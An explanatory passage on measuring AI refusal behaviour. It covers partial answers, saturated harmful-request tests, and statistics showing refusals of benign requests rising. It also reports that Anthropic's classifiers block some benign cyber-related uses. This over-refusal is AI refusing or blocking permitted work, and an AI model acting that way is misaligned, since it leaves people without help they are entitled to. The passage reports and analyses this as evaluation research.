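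A reply that helps with only part of a request is difficult to capture with an over-refusal rate and a harmless response rate. If someone asks about a dangerous chemical, a model might explain how to store it safely and leave out how to misuse it. An over-refusal rate records only that the model didn't refuse, so a vague or incomplete answer can count as a success. A harmless response rate counts a curt refusal the same as a thoughtful one, and a mildly unsafe reply the same as a catastrophic one. Raters in a live comparison can notice these differences, although an Elo score doesn't record which of them decided the vote.

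Anthropic partly makes up for this with longer test conversations and written descriptions. In its July report, it noted that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable for reducing harm, which neither rate would show.

The rates also depend heavily on the prompts, and very high rates stop being informative. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the test of harmful requests "saturated" at 99.78% and focuses instead on refusals of benign requests, which rose to 0.23% from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Mythos Preview tests also added a category for illegal and controlled substances, so overall rates from earlier cards may not be comparable.

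A model's refusal rate can understate how often users are refused, because Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests or replies. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline cyber-related uses as a precaution. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.
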